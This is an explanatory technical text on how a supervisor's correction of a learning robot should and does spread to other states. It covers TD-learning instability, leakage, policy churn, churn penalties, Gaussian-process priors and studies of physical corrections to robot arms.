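Each update moves the weight 8% further from zero. If a correction left w at −0.1, another 60 updates at s would bring it to about −10 with no further penalty.

This happens because an update at s changes the estimate V(s) in proportion to the kernel value k(s, s), and changes the target in proportion to γk(s′, s). Here these are 1 and 1.8, so each update moves the target 1.8 times as far as the estimate and widens the gap between them. DQN keeps its target fixed for a while by computing it with an older copy of the network, which slows the growth in this example but doesn't stop it. If the robot trains at s until its estimate matches each fixed target, the weight grows by a factor of 1.8 every time the software refreshes the copy.

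Training on s′ as well would solve the problem. If the trip ends at s′ with a reward of 0, each update there multiplies the weight by 0.6. In this example A = 4d(s′) − 0.8d(s), which is positive as long as the robot trains on s less than five times as often as on s′. A robot that learns evenly from its own trips meets this condition because it reaches s′ every time it leaves s.

Corrections can upset this balance. A supervisor who always takes over at s leaves many records of s but none of the robot reaching s′ by itself. Software may also replay corrected steps more often than they occurred, as Proxy Value Propagation does. Agents trained that way still learned to drive well, so an unbalanced batch doesn't always cause divergence.

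Penedones and colleagues note that divergence requires function approximation, bootstrapping and data from a different policy, a combination known as the "deadly triad". Lyle and colleagues identify interference as the main cause of this instability.

### Leakage across sharp boundaries

TD learning can also spread a correction to the wrong states even when it converges. Suppose a glass wall with no opening separates the wet ramp from a dry corridor. If the network receives only map coordinates, positions on either side of the glass have almost the same inputs, although their values should be very different. A network that fits this boundary poorly will also lower the values just across the wall from the ramp. Bootstrapping then lowers the values of corridor positions from which the robot drives to that spot. Penedones and colleagues call this leakage propagation.

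The demonstration used an agent that moved at random through a two-dimensional space with walls and reward zones. The network received the agent's coordinates and learned from 100 recorded trajectories, with γ = 0.99. The errors stayed in narrow strips beside the walls with Monte Carlo targets but spread much further with TD targets. On a map with two sealed rooms and a reward in only one, TD learning gave the other room a positive value, although its true value was 0.

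For a simpler case, Penedones and colleagues calculated the spread exactly. An agent moves along the states 0, 1, 2 and so on, going right with probability p, which is below one half, and otherwise left. At state 0 it can only go right. All rewards are 0, so every true value is 0, but the approximator has a fixed error e at state 0. TD learning then converges to

V(s) = e × cˢ, where c = [1 − √(1 − 4p(1 − p)γ²)] / (2pγ)

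With p = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, c is about 0.73, so 21% of the error remains five states away. With γ = 0.99, 80% remains. Monte Carlo learning would confine the error to state 0. A discount factor high enough to carry a correction back to a distant cause therefore also spreads approximation errors further.

Penedones and colleagues explain the leak with a result by Yann Ollivier. For random walks like these, TD learning minimizes γ times the error in the differences between successive values plus (1 − γ) times the error in the values themselves. At γ = 0.99, almost all the weight is on the differences, so a smooth slope down from the wrong value gives a smaller weighted sum than a sudden drop to the right one.

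A better description of the states greatly reduced the problem. Penedones and colleagues used their knowledge of one map to increase the distance between points on opposite sides of a wall before passing them to the value network. TD learning then produced sharp boundaries and much smaller errors. Two automatic methods gave smaller but significant improvements. One learned which states tend to occur close together in time, and the other learned the agent's average discounted future position. The second method follows Dayan's argument that generalization should depend on where states lead. It had to learn those future positions from complete trajectories, because learning them by TD would have caused the same leak.

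### How much neighbouring states benefit

Successive camera images usually look alike, so an update at one moment should also improve the value estimates for nearby moments. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) tested this in the Atari games MsPacman, Asterix and Seaquest, with ten runs per game. After an update on one recorded step, the researchers measured how much the squared TD error fell at steps up to 30 before or after it.

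Some networks were trained on fixed targets, such as the returns in recordings of an expert agent or that agent's values. These updates also improved predictions at neighbouring steps, mainly within about ten steps. Other networks used Q-learning, which bootstraps, and the benefit to neighbouring steps was more than ten times smaller and disappeared over a shorter distance. With the optimizers RMSProp and plain gradient descent, predictions at neighbouring steps became slightly worse.

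The result held for agents that learned to play from scratch. The benefit was smaller still for networks that applied Q-learning to the expert's recordings, so having less data does not explain the difference. Bengio and colleagues attribute it to bootstrapping, and their tests of TD(λ) support this. As λ approached 1 and the targets relied less on the network's own estimates, the gradients at neighbouring steps became more alike. At high enough λ, updates also helped neighbouring steps more than under Q-learning.

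Bengio and colleagues' explanation starts from the signs of the TD errors. After an update at state x, the improvement at state y is roughly proportional to

δ(x)δ(y)k(x, y)

If the kernel between two states is positive but their TD errors have opposite signs, an update at one state makes the other's estimate worse. Suppose there are no rewards, γ is 1 and the estimates along a path are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Each TD error before the last state is +1, so neighbouring states need the same change. With estimates of 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors alternate between +1 and −1, and an update that raises every value helps only half the states. In MsPacman, networks did much worse when they combined strong interference with TD errors that often changed sign between neighbouring steps.

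Lyle and colleagues give another reason why TD learning may limit generalization, based on the order in which it removes errors. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every value is too high by 1. The TD error is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the values fall very slowly. If the values are instead too high by 1 and too low by 1 at alternate steps, the TD error at a high value is −0.99 − 1 = −1.99, and TD learning removes the error 199 times faster. A network therefore has to fit sharp differences between neighbouring states before it has learned the broad shape of the value function. They argue that this early training makes the network generalize less later.

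To test this, they made a separate update for each of many recorded steps and measured how it changed the values at all the others. They then computed the update rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in those changes. A table has the highest possible rank because each update changes only one entry. If a single parameter determined every value, the rank would be 1.

The update rank of DQN agents rose when they trained on Atari games with frequent rewards, so they behaved more like tables. Without rewards, the rank stayed low. Lyle and colleagues also compared value networks with policy networks in ProcGen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. Critics that shared no parameters with the policy had the highest update ranks, at least early in training. Feedback on an action may therefore spread more widely if it updates a policy than if it updates a separate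 critic.

Copying a trained policy into a fresh network recovered some of the lost generalization. The copy did at least as well as the original on new levels, and much better in several games. It learned from a finished policy, so it never had to fit the non-smooth early targets.

### When one update changes many choices

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that one Q-learning update often changes what an agent would do in a large share of other states, even though the Atari results suggest that an update does little for those states. They compared the highest-valued action in sampled states before and after a single update. In DoubleDQN, a common variant of DQN, the action changed in about 9% of states, although each update used only 32 recorded steps. In R2D2, a larger agent with a different network and optimizer, it changed in about 6%. They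 had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Bengio and colleagues measured whether values improved, while Schaul and colleagues counted changes in the highest-ranked action. If the robot values the ramp at 2.01 and the lift at 2.00, lowering the ramp's value by 0.02 reverses the choice but barely changes the TD error. Updates can also improve some values and worsen others, so they can change many choices with little average benefit.

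Schaul and colleagues tested how much close choices between actions contribute to policy churn by using Advantage Learning, which lowers the values of inferior actions and so widens their gap from the best one. Churn fell substantially but did not disappear. In another test, they took agents already trained on 50 million frames and replaced the Q-learning targets with observed returns, and the amount of churn was similar. Bengio and colleagues had found that training on observed returns helps neighbouring states much more than training on Q-learning targets, so how often choices change is a poor guide to how useful the changes are. Neither group measured both churn and the benefit to neighbouring states in the same network, which would be the most direct comparison.

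The type of approximator had a much larger effect. Churn dropped sharply when Schaul and colleagues froze part of the network so that only a linear layer could learn, and it was higher in deeper networks. They concluded that churn mainly results from noisy updates to a deep network, where each update can affect every state and action.

Most of these changes probably weren't improvements. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent's performance had stopped changing. But the changes helped the agents explore. DoubleDQN still learned many games without random actions. When Schaul and colleagues also kept most of these changes from affecting its behaviour, its performance collapsed in most games.

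So if someone corrects such an agent and it then acts differently in other states, that is only weak evidence that the correction caused the change. The delivery robot might avoid a tenth of its usual routes after a correction, but an update on unrelated data might have had a similar effect.

### Churn that feeds on itself

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, extended the idea of churn to the values themselves. Suppose an update on a training batch changes the parameters from w to w′. For a separate reference batch B that shares no data with the training batch, the value churn is the average absolute change:

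C(w, w′, B) = average over (s, a) in B of |Q_w′(s, a) − Q_w(s, a)|

For a single training example and a small update, the change at each reference point is again ηδ times the kernel. Policy churn is defined the same way, with the policy's outputs in place of values.

Churn from one update can affect the next in a cycle that Tang and Berseth call the chain effect:

1. An update changes values and policy outputs outside the training batch.
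2. The changed values alter which actions look best, and the changed policy alters which next actions the TD targets use.
3. The next update trains on these altered targets and choices, which causes more churn.

A correction that spreads to the dry ramp can therefore affect other states. If the dry ramp's lower value makes the lift look better, the targets for earlier states now depend on the lift, and an error in the lift's value spreads to them too.

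Tang and Berseth's method, CHAIN, adds a penalty to ordinary training. For a value network it minimizes

TD loss on the training batch + c × average over B of [Q_w(s, a) − Q_old(s, a)]²

Q_old is the network from one update earlier, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally the penalty would compare the outputs before and after the coming update, but the new parameters are not yet available, so CHAIN uses the previous update instead.

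In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, this penalty reduced value churn and policy churn in DoubleDQN and improved learning speed and final scores. For TD3 and SAC, two actor-critic methods for continuous control, a penalty on value churn helped only slightly. Tang and Berseth suggest that the delayed copy of the critic already limits value churn. Reducing policy churn often helped more.

They also tested IQL, which learns from a fixed set of recordings, on six maze tasks:

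| Maze task | IQL | With value penalty | With policy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 77.0 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| Small, diverse data | 54.3 | 71.7 | 62.5 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| Medium, diverse data | 73.8 | 66.7 | 76.7 |
| Large | 42.0 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Large, diverse data | 30.3 | 31.7 | 26.7 |

Each penalty improved five of the six scores, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The gains were clearer with larger networks. With networks four times as wide, the policy penalty raised PPO's final score from 3,014 to 4,917 on a simulated four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 on a simulated humanoid.

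CHAIN draws its reference batch at random, so its penalty discourages both wanted and unwanted changes. If the supervisor objected to wet floors, the penalty protects the dry ramp's value, but it also makes it harder to lower the value of other wet ramps. A strong enough penalty would push the kernel between different states towards 0 and make the network behave like a lookup table. An engineer who knew what the supervisor meant could fill the reference batch with dry ramps only, but Tang and Berseth did not test selective batches.

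### A kernel that changes during training

Agents that face a series of tasks often lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) connect this loss to the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of sampled states. They argue that as training continues, gradients at different states become more alike and the matrix loses rank. Each update then changes more outputs outside its batch, and the resulting churn makes the gradients still more alike.

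The C-CHAIN method keeps the churn penalty on throughout the series of tasks. In tests with PPO on all 16 ProcGen games, each with a series of five levels and two million steps per level, C-CHAIN's average scores totaled 101.8, compared with 55.0 for plain PPO and 77.3 for the best competing method. Restarting PPO with a fresh network at every level gave 70.8, so C-CHAIN's advantage did not come only from avoiding interference from earlier levels. It had the highest score in 14 of the 16 games.

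On four simpler control tasks, PPO with the churn penalty had the best total score but led only on Mountain Car. There it learned slowly at first and then improved steadily, while plain PPO learned faster and then collapsed. Tang and colleagues suggest the penalty may have slowed the spread of useful exploration from one state to another. If so, this is a small example of undergeneralization caused by reducing churn.

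*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with neuroevolution, which improves networks by selecting among varied copies. None of the neuroevolution methods lost kernel rank. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, lost it in the MiniGrid tasks, but the measured rank there also varied with room size, and a random walk produced fewer distinct views in larger rooms. A low rank can therefore mean that the sampled states look alike, even if the network has not changed.

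Lyle and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite trend, since DQN's update rank rose during training. But they studied value learning on single games and measured the changes that updates caused, whereas Tang and colleagues studied PPO across several tasks and used inner products of gradients. Neither trend holds for every agent. The same correction could therefore spread widely in one robot and narrowly in another, or spread differently in the same robot after another month of training.

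Changing the network's design is an alternative to adding a penalty. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* proposes InterpLayers, which combine a fixed path through each layer with a learned one, in proportions that depend on the input. This bounds churn and prevents the kernel's rank from collapsing. InterpLayers performed about as well as the leading training methods, and the improvement remained when they were combined with those methods.

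## How far a correction should reach

The discount factor, the features and the network's parameters all affect how far a correction spreads, but none of them depends on what the supervisor wanted. The right reach should depend on that. Her correction is evidence about what she wants, so it should change the robot's estimate for another situation only as much as it helps predict what she would want there. If her objection to the wet ramp makes it more likely that she would object to a wet lobby, the lobby's value should fall, but a dry corridor's value shouldn't change if the objection gives no evidence about it.

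After a correction, the new value of a state should be its average over everything the person who made the correction might want, weighted by how likely each possibility now is. This average has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate from the same evidence, so a learner that spreads the correction more or less widely than this will do worse on average across the people who might have made it.

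Even an ideal learner will overgeneralize some supervisors' corrections until it has more evidence. Suppose half of the supervisors who stop a robot on a wet ramp object to the water and half object to the slope. The learner's best estimate then lowers the value of dry ramps by half the wet ramp's penalty, which is too much for the first group and too little for the second.

### The formula for one correction

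We can apply this standard numerically using a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Under it, the values of any set of states have a joint normal distribution. The designer supplies a mean μ(s), the current estimate, and a kernel k(s, s′), the covariance between the values of two states. *Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Using Gaussian Process* (2018) describes the choice of kernel as reflecting prior beliefs about how values correlate.

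If a correction suggests that the value at s\* is y, with noise of variance σ², the estimate at any state s changes by

Δμ(s) = k(s, s\*) / (k(s\*, s\*) + σ²) × (y − μ(s\*))

The last factor, the residual, is the difference between the correction and the current estimate. The fraction is the share of the residual that carries over to s. A neural network update has the same form, but it uses the network's gradient kernel instead of k and multiplies by a learning rate instead of dividing.

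A common choice is the RBF kernel, k(s, s′) = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two states and ℓ is the length over which values stay similar. Distance can mean metres, or any other measure of how much two situations differ. With a length of 2, a prior variance of 1, σ² = 0.25 and a residual of −1, the results are:

| Distance from the corrected state | Change in value | Remaining variance |
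|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.49 | 0.71 |
| 4 | −0.11 | 0.99 |

The corrected state's value changes by only 0.8 because the person may have made a mistake. At distance 4, the value barely changes and the uncertainty is almost as high as before. An ordinary value network doesn't estimate uncertainty, so its output can't distinguish a state with good evidence of being harmless from one with no evidence at all.

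The noise scales every change by the same factor, while the kernel determines their relative sizes. If the supervisor repeats the correction at the same place, the value there approaches −1, but the change at distance 4 never exceeds 0.14. The robot would learn more about those distant states from a correction somewhere else.

### A prior over rewards gives both routes

A kernel on values has to correlate the values of two states if they look alike or if one leads to the other. Starting with a prior over rewards is easier, because what a supervisor likes is a separate question from where the robot's actions lead.

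Let K(u, s\*) be the prior covariance between the rewards at u and s\*. A correction that informs about the reward at s\* changes the expected reward at every state u:

Δr(u) = K(u, s\*) / (K(s\*, s\*) + σ²) × (y − r̄(s\*))

Here r̄ is the mean reward before the correction. Values are a linear function of rewards, V = Mr, where M is the successor matrix that counts discounted future visits. The change in value is therefore

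ΔV(s) = Σᵤ M(s, u) × Δr(u)

The covariance K spreads the correction to similar states, and M carries it back to the states that lead to them. A linear function of a Gaussian process is also Gaussian, so M carries the robot's uncertainty back in the same way. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses this property to estimate integrals.

Take the two paths that lead to a wet ramp and a dry ramp, with every trip ending after the ramp. Suppose all rewards have a prior variance of 1, σ² is 0.25 and the supervisor's objection gives a residual of −1 at the wet ramp. If the two ramps' rewards have a correlation of 0.5 and the paths' rewards are independent of them, the changes are:

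| State | Uncorrelated ramps, γ = 0.9 | Correlated ramps, γ = 0 | Correlated ramps, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet ramp | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Path to the wet ramp | −0.72 | 0 | −0.72 |
| Dry ramp | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Path to the dry ramp | 0 | 0 | −0.36 |

The path to the dry ramp loses value because the dry ramp resembles the wet one, even though the path itself neither resembles the wet ramp nor leads to it. These figures assume that the robot keeps to its routes. If it could go around a ramp, the paths would lose less value.

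How far a correction should spread also depends on what it is about. In the five-square corridor, suppose the rewards are independent and the supervisor says "no" at s4 to everything from there onwards. She may be objecting to what comes next, so the value of s5 should fall too. With the same variances and noise, the value of s3 falls by 0.79, s4 by 0.88 and s5 by 0.44. If her "no" concerned only the reward at s4, the value of s5 would not change.

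Gaussian-process TD learning puts the prior on the values themselves and takes the dynamics from the robot's experience. Ghavamzadeh, Engel and Valko (2016), in *Bayesian Policy Gradient and Actor-Critic Algorithms*, credit the method to papers by Engel and others from 2003 and 2005. It treats each reward as a noisy observation of a difference between two action values:

r(zᵢ) = Q(zᵢ) − γQ(zᵢ₊₁) + noise

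Each z is a state together with an action. A matrix H collects the coefficients 1 and −γ, one row per step. If the matrix K now holds the prior covariances between the visited pairs, k(z) holds those between z and each visited pair, and Σ is the noise covariance, the new estimate is

Q̂(z) = k(z)ᵀHᵀ(HKHᵀ + Σ)⁻¹r

*Sparse Gaussian Process Temporal Difference Learning for Marine Robot Navigation* (2018) says that the matrix H distinguishes this method from ordinary Gaussian-process regression, because H encodes the correlations that the Bellman equation imposes. A correction spreads to similar states through the kernel and along the sequence of visited states through H.

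With the noise model that Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe, Σ = σ²HHᵀ, the formula for a complete trip simplifies to k(z)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹H⁻¹r, where H⁻¹r is the list of discounted returns. Suppose the prior treats the corridor's squares as unrelated, each with variance 1, and σ² is 0.25. After one pass with a reward of −1 at s4, the values from s1 to s5 are −0.58, −0.65, −0.72, −0.80 and 0. The values of s1 to s4 have each made 80% of their final change, whereas one-step TD had not changed s1 after three passes. With a kernel that relates similar squares, the same pass would also change the values of similar squares in other corridors.

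### Filling in the rest of a movement

Researchers have tested the choice of reach most directly on robot arms, where a person corrects one point of a planned movement and the software has to infer the rest. Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, describe a planned movement ξ as a series of waypoints, each a position of the arm's joints. The person moves the waypoint at time t to a new position q̄. The robot then looks for the movement ξ̄ that she had in mind by solving

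minimize ½‖ξ̄ − ξ‖²_A, subject to ξ̄(t) = q̄, ξ̄(0) = ξ(0) and ξ̄(T) = ξ(T)

The new movement must pass through the corrected waypoint, keep the same start and end, and otherwise stay as close as possible to the old one. The matrix A defines closeness through ‖x‖²_A = xᵀAx, and its inverse, A⁻¹, determines how the correction spreads. A⁻¹ therefore acts as the kernel, with σ² = 0 because the robot treats the new waypoint as exact.

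Suppose a movement has nine waypoints and a person shifts the middle one by 10 cm. Three choices of A give the following shifts, in centimetres:

| Waypoints away from the correction | Euclidean norm | RBF kernel, width 1 | Velocity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 4 (start or end) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Euclidean norm moves only the corrected waypoint, which makes the arm jerk. The velocity norm penalizes changes in speed between neighbouring waypoints and spreads the shift evenly to both ends. The RBF kernel has an adjustable width.

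The robot then learns from the whole inferred movement. Its cost function is a weighted sum of features φ, such as distance from the table, and the update is

w ← w − β[φ(ξ̄) − φ(ξ)]

The learning rate is β. A correction spreads twice, first along the current movement and then, through the weights, to every later movement. Zhang and Dragan learn costs rather than values, but the costs determine the values of any policy, so an error in the first spread ends up in both the costs and the values.

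Zhang and Dragan simulated 25 random scenes for each combination of the number of object types and the number of objects of each type. The simulated user always corrected the waypoint furthest from the ideal movement. In simple scenes, wide spread led to lower costs. In cluttered scenes, narrow spread did better, because a wide shift also moved the arm relative to objects unrelated to the correction, and the robot changed its weights for those too. The velocity norm did somewhat better than the Euclidean norm overall, except in heavily cluttered scenes with many object types. Zhang and Dragan tuned the learning rate separately for each norm, so the differences don't merely reflect larger updates.

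In their user study, 26 students taught a seven-jointed arm to carry a cup low over the table and away from a laptop. Each student used both the Euclidean and the velocity norm, making up to five corrections with each. The velocity norm led to lower costs overall (F(1,277) = 48.3, p < 0.0001), though the advantage was clear in one of the two scenes and only marginally significant in the other. Participants also found that the movements inferred with the velocity norm matched their intentions better (F(1,22) = 37.1, p < 0.0001), and they rated its later plans higher (F(1,22) = 11.2, p = 0.003).

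Participants also favored the velocity norm in the survey afterwards. They thought that the robot understood the task better by the end (p = 0.017), that it needed less repeated correction (p = 0.003) and that they could anticipate its response more easily (p < 0.0001). They did not find the arm any easier to handle physically (p = 0.78).

Zhang and Dragan designed one of the two scenes to call for local corrections, but the velocity norm had the lower average cost in both. Only the simulations, then, support narrow spread in clutter. The participants were reproducing a movement that the researchers had shown them, so the study did not test how far people's own preferences extend. Someone must also choose the norm in advance, which Zhang and Dragan consider the method's biggest limitation.

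### Which feature did she mean?

A push on a robot arm changes several things at once. Someone who pushes the arm down to bring a cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues treat the person's objective as a hidden set of weights θ, one for each feature of the task, and each push as evidence about it:

P(θ | push) ∝ P(push | θ) × P(θ)

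They assume that people tend to choose pushes that improve the movement by their own standards without much effort. With some approximations, the most probable weights follow a simple rule:

θ ← θ + α[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

Φ sums each feature along a movement, ξ_r is the robot's plan, and ξ_h is the movement inferred from the push. Losey and colleagues call this all-at-once learning because every feature that changed gets a new weight. Their one-at-a-time rule assumes that each push has one purpose and changes only the weight of the feature that the push altered most.

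In a simulation, a program that corrected the robot perfectly got the same result with all-at-once and one-at-a-time learning. A second program made noisy corrections and tended to pull the cup towards the person by accident. It had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average with all-at-once learning and 3.56 with one-at-a-time learning. Some of the extra corrections undid what the robot had learned by mistake.

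Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm. In the first task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the second it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better (p < 0.0001) |
| Final error in cup angle | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
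| Final error in height | One-at-a-time worse (p < 0.001) | One-at-a-time better (p < 0.0001) |

One-at-a-time learning also made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, and participants reported less need to undo things. They knew which rule the robot was using, which may have influenced their answers. Neither rule reduced the time or force participants put into corrections.

Oddly, the rule did worse on height in the task that seems to suit it best, where only height needed to change. This may be because, when a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it, the robot applied the whole update to the angle and learned nothing about height. Updating only one feature protects the others from unintended changes, but choosing the wrong feature does more harm than it would if the update were spread across several.

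This problem is harder for the delivery robot. When the supervisor steers it from the wet ramp to a dry lift, wetness and slope both drop from 1 to 0, so the largest-change rule cannot choose between the two features.

Even so, a robot should extend a correction beyond the moment of contact. In an earlier experiment by Losey and colleagues, ten people corrected an arm that learned from their pushes and one that returned to its original plan when they let go. They pushed the learning arm less hard and for less time (p < 0.0001 for both), and rated its understanding 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other arm.

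### When no known objective explains the correction

Both rules assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person cares about. If it doesn't, it will put the correction down to something else. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, let the robot estimate how well any of its known objectives explains what the person did. They add a number β, called situational confidence, to the model of human behaviour:

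P(action | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the action under θ)

A large β means the person's actions are nearly ideal for the objective θ, while a β of 0 means they look random. If β is low for every θ the robot considers, the robot probably lacks the objective the person has in mind.

The full calculation is too slow while someone is pushing an arm, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. The software measures how the push u changed the features it knows about.
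2. It finds the smallest push u\* that would have produced the same changes.
3. It estimates confidence as β̂ = n / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)], where n is the number of dimensions of the push and λ sets the cost of effort.
4. From β̂ and the size of the feature changes, it computes the probability p that a known objective explains the push.
5. It multiplies the usual update by p.

Suppose n/2λ is 1 and the smallest sufficient push has size 1. If the person pushes with size 1.1, β̂ is about 4.8. If she pushes with size 3, mostly sideways, β̂ is 0.125, because much of her effort didn't change the features the robot knows. A lower β̂ shrinks the update towards zero. In the Gaussian-process formula, this is like treating the correction as noisier. Raising σ² from 0.25 to 4 would reduce the drop in the corrected state's value from 0.8 to 0.2, and the changes at all other states would shrink in proportion.

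Bobu and colleagues learned the link between β̂ and p from recorded pushes by 12 people. They knew what each person was trying to change, so they could check whether the robot had the relevant feature. They then compared the method with ordinary updates in a study with 12 participants and four tasks. In two tasks, the robot lacked the feature that people were correcting. There, using the confidence estimate brought its final behaviour closer to the ideal than ordinary updates did (p-value 0.001), and its weights changed less during learning (p-value 0.0025). In the other two tasks, the methods did equally well (p-value 0.9991 for behaviour).

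Participants noticed less unintended learning (p = 0.005), but they did not think the robot completed or understood the task better. This is expected, because shrinking an update only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that a robot could stop and ask for clarification when its confidence is low under every objective.

The method fails when a feature the robot already has happens to explain a correction made for another reason. In one test, people guided the arm to keep a cup away from their bodies, and some of their movements also avoided a laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the body, so it concluded with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. A delivery robot with a slope sensor but no floor sensor would make the same mistake. Slope would explain the supervisor's takeover, so the robot would remain confident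 and stop using dry ramps. Large neural networks may be especially prone to this, since Bobu and colleagues warn that a very flexible set of objectives nearly always contains one that fits a single correction.

### Objections to the Bayesian standard

The most serious objection is that the prior is a guess. The RBF kernel above would lower the value at distance 4 by 0.0003 with a length of 1 and by 0.49 with a length of 4. The supervisor gives the same correction in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

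Ghavamzadeh and colleagues compare a poor kernel to an inaccurate prior in any Bayesian method, or to a bad representation in any other kind of learning. On a simple control problem, their Bayesian method learned better policies than a Monte Carlo method when each update used 10 or more sample paths, but worse ones with five, because it then relied more on its prior. A single correction is an even smaller sample, so the prior would probably matter even more. However, a variant that took smaller steps when its estimate was uncertain did better than Monte Carlo even with five paths.

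Non-Bayesian methods also have to guess how far a correction should spread. A table assumes that the value of one state gives no information about the value of any other, and a neural network uses whatever kernel its training produced. An engineer can at least inspect an explicit prior and fit it to earlier corrections from many supervisors. An engineer can also rely less on any single prior by combining several. *Robust and Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning Using An Ensemble of Gaussian Processes* (2021), for example, uses several Gaussian processes instead of one. None of this helps if every candidate prior leaves out what the supervisor cares about.

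People also correct inconsistently. The noise term handles errors that cancel out over time, but many human errors don't. The simulated person who kept pulling the cup closer had a steady bias, and trainers judge the same action differently depending on what the agent did before. Sometimes corrections only seem inconsistent because the software processes each one separately.

In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), nine people corrected two robot arms that were carrying a grocery bag to the wrong place. Participants could push only one arm at a time, so the first push squeezed or stretched the bag and the next one restored its shape. Software that interpreted each push separately inferred from the first that the bag's shape didn't matter. It identified the right objective out of three in 31% of trials, about as often as guessing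 would. Software that used only the final movement was right in 53% of trials, and a method that scored the whole sequence, including the movements in between and the person's effort, was right in 82%.

In a simpler simulated task with one robot, the final movement was about as informative as the whole sequence, so modelling the sequence is most useful when a person can't fix everything at once. Two takeovers of the delivery robot in a row may be parts of one instruction. If the supervisor steers it off the ramp and then back from the edge of a loading dock, the second correction doesn't cancel the first.

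A third objection is that a cautious learner takes more of the supervisor's time, because she has to repeat herself. Suppose her dislike of a wet ramp has a part shared by all wet ramps and a part specific to that ramp, with a total prior variance of 1 and σ² = 0.25. If the shared part makes up 80% of the variance, one correction with a residual of −1 lowers the value of every other wet ramp by 0.64. If it makes up 20%, the same correction lowers them by only 0.16. She then has to correct ten different ramps before the value of the next one has fallen by a total of 0.64, and users may well give up before then.

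Part of the answer is to separate what the robot believes from what it does. It can avoid dry ramps for now without concluding that they are bad. Suppose it gives a 30% chance that her objection covers dry ramps, a needless detour costs 1 and driving where she objects costs 20. Driving has an expected cost of 0.3 × 20 = 6, and the detour costs 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the robot should take the detour. If driving where she objects costs only 1, the expected cost of driving is 0.3 and the robot should use the ramp. In general, it should avoid the ramp when the probability exceeds

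cost of a needless detour / (cost of a needless detour + cost of an unwanted drive)

This threshold is about 5% in the first case and 50% in the second. Widening the kernel instead to make the robot careful would distort its estimates, and later evidence would have to correct them.

Asking can be better than either choice. In the first case, a reliable answer would save 0.7 on the next trip and 35 over 50 such trips. A question about scope is worth a brief interruption when the situation will recur, the possible errors are serious and the robot is unsure. The robot should ask about a case where the readings of the correction disagree. "Would you also stop me on a dry ramp?" helps show whether the supervisor objected to the water or the slope, but a question about another wet ramp hardly does. People can also say unprompted how far a correction applies, although a learner may not respect those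 limits. Their answers are noisy evidence too, because a supervisor may not have thought about dry ramps until the robot asked.

### What would justify each reading of the wet ramp

The supervisor's single takeover supports several readings, and a prior can say how much weight each should get. Suppose the penalty she has in mind is the sum of three independent parts: one for water, one for slopes and one for the particular place. Let their prior variances be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The covariance between two places is then 0.4 if both are wet, plus 0.4 if both are ramps, plus 0.2 if they are the same place. The first column of figures below shows the changes after her takeover, with a residual of −1 and σ² = 0.25. Each of the other columns adds one later event:

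| Place | After the takeover | She then accepts a drive up a dry ramp | She then objects in a wet lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corrected ramp | −0.80 | −0.76 | −0.88 |
| Another wet ramp | −0.64 | −0.58 | −0.78 |
| A new dry ramp | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| A new wet floor, flat | −0.32 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| A dry floor, flat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her acceptance of a dry ramp makes wet floors look worse, although she has said nothing about them, because slope is now less likely to have been the problem and water is more likely. Her objection in the lobby likewise makes dry ramps look somewhat better. The robot can count her silence as acceptance only if she was watching. If she may have looked away, the engineer should give that silence a larger σ².

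The variances are invented, and a different prior would give different figures, but the evidence for each reading is the same:

- **Only that ramp.** She lets the robot use other wet ramps, or she points out the worn surface.
- **All ramps.** She stops the robot on dry ramps too.
- **Wet floors.** She objects in a wet lobby and accepts dry ramps.
- **The turn off the covered walkway.** She takes over at the turn on a later trip, or objects to the outdoor route even when the robot would leave it before the ramp.

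The last reading also depends on whether the map has a detour around the ramp. If it has none, the turn should lose value even if she objects only to the ramp. If there is an easy detour, the turn should lose little value unless she objects to the outdoor route itself. The timing of one takeover can't show which she objects to, since she may not have seen the turn.

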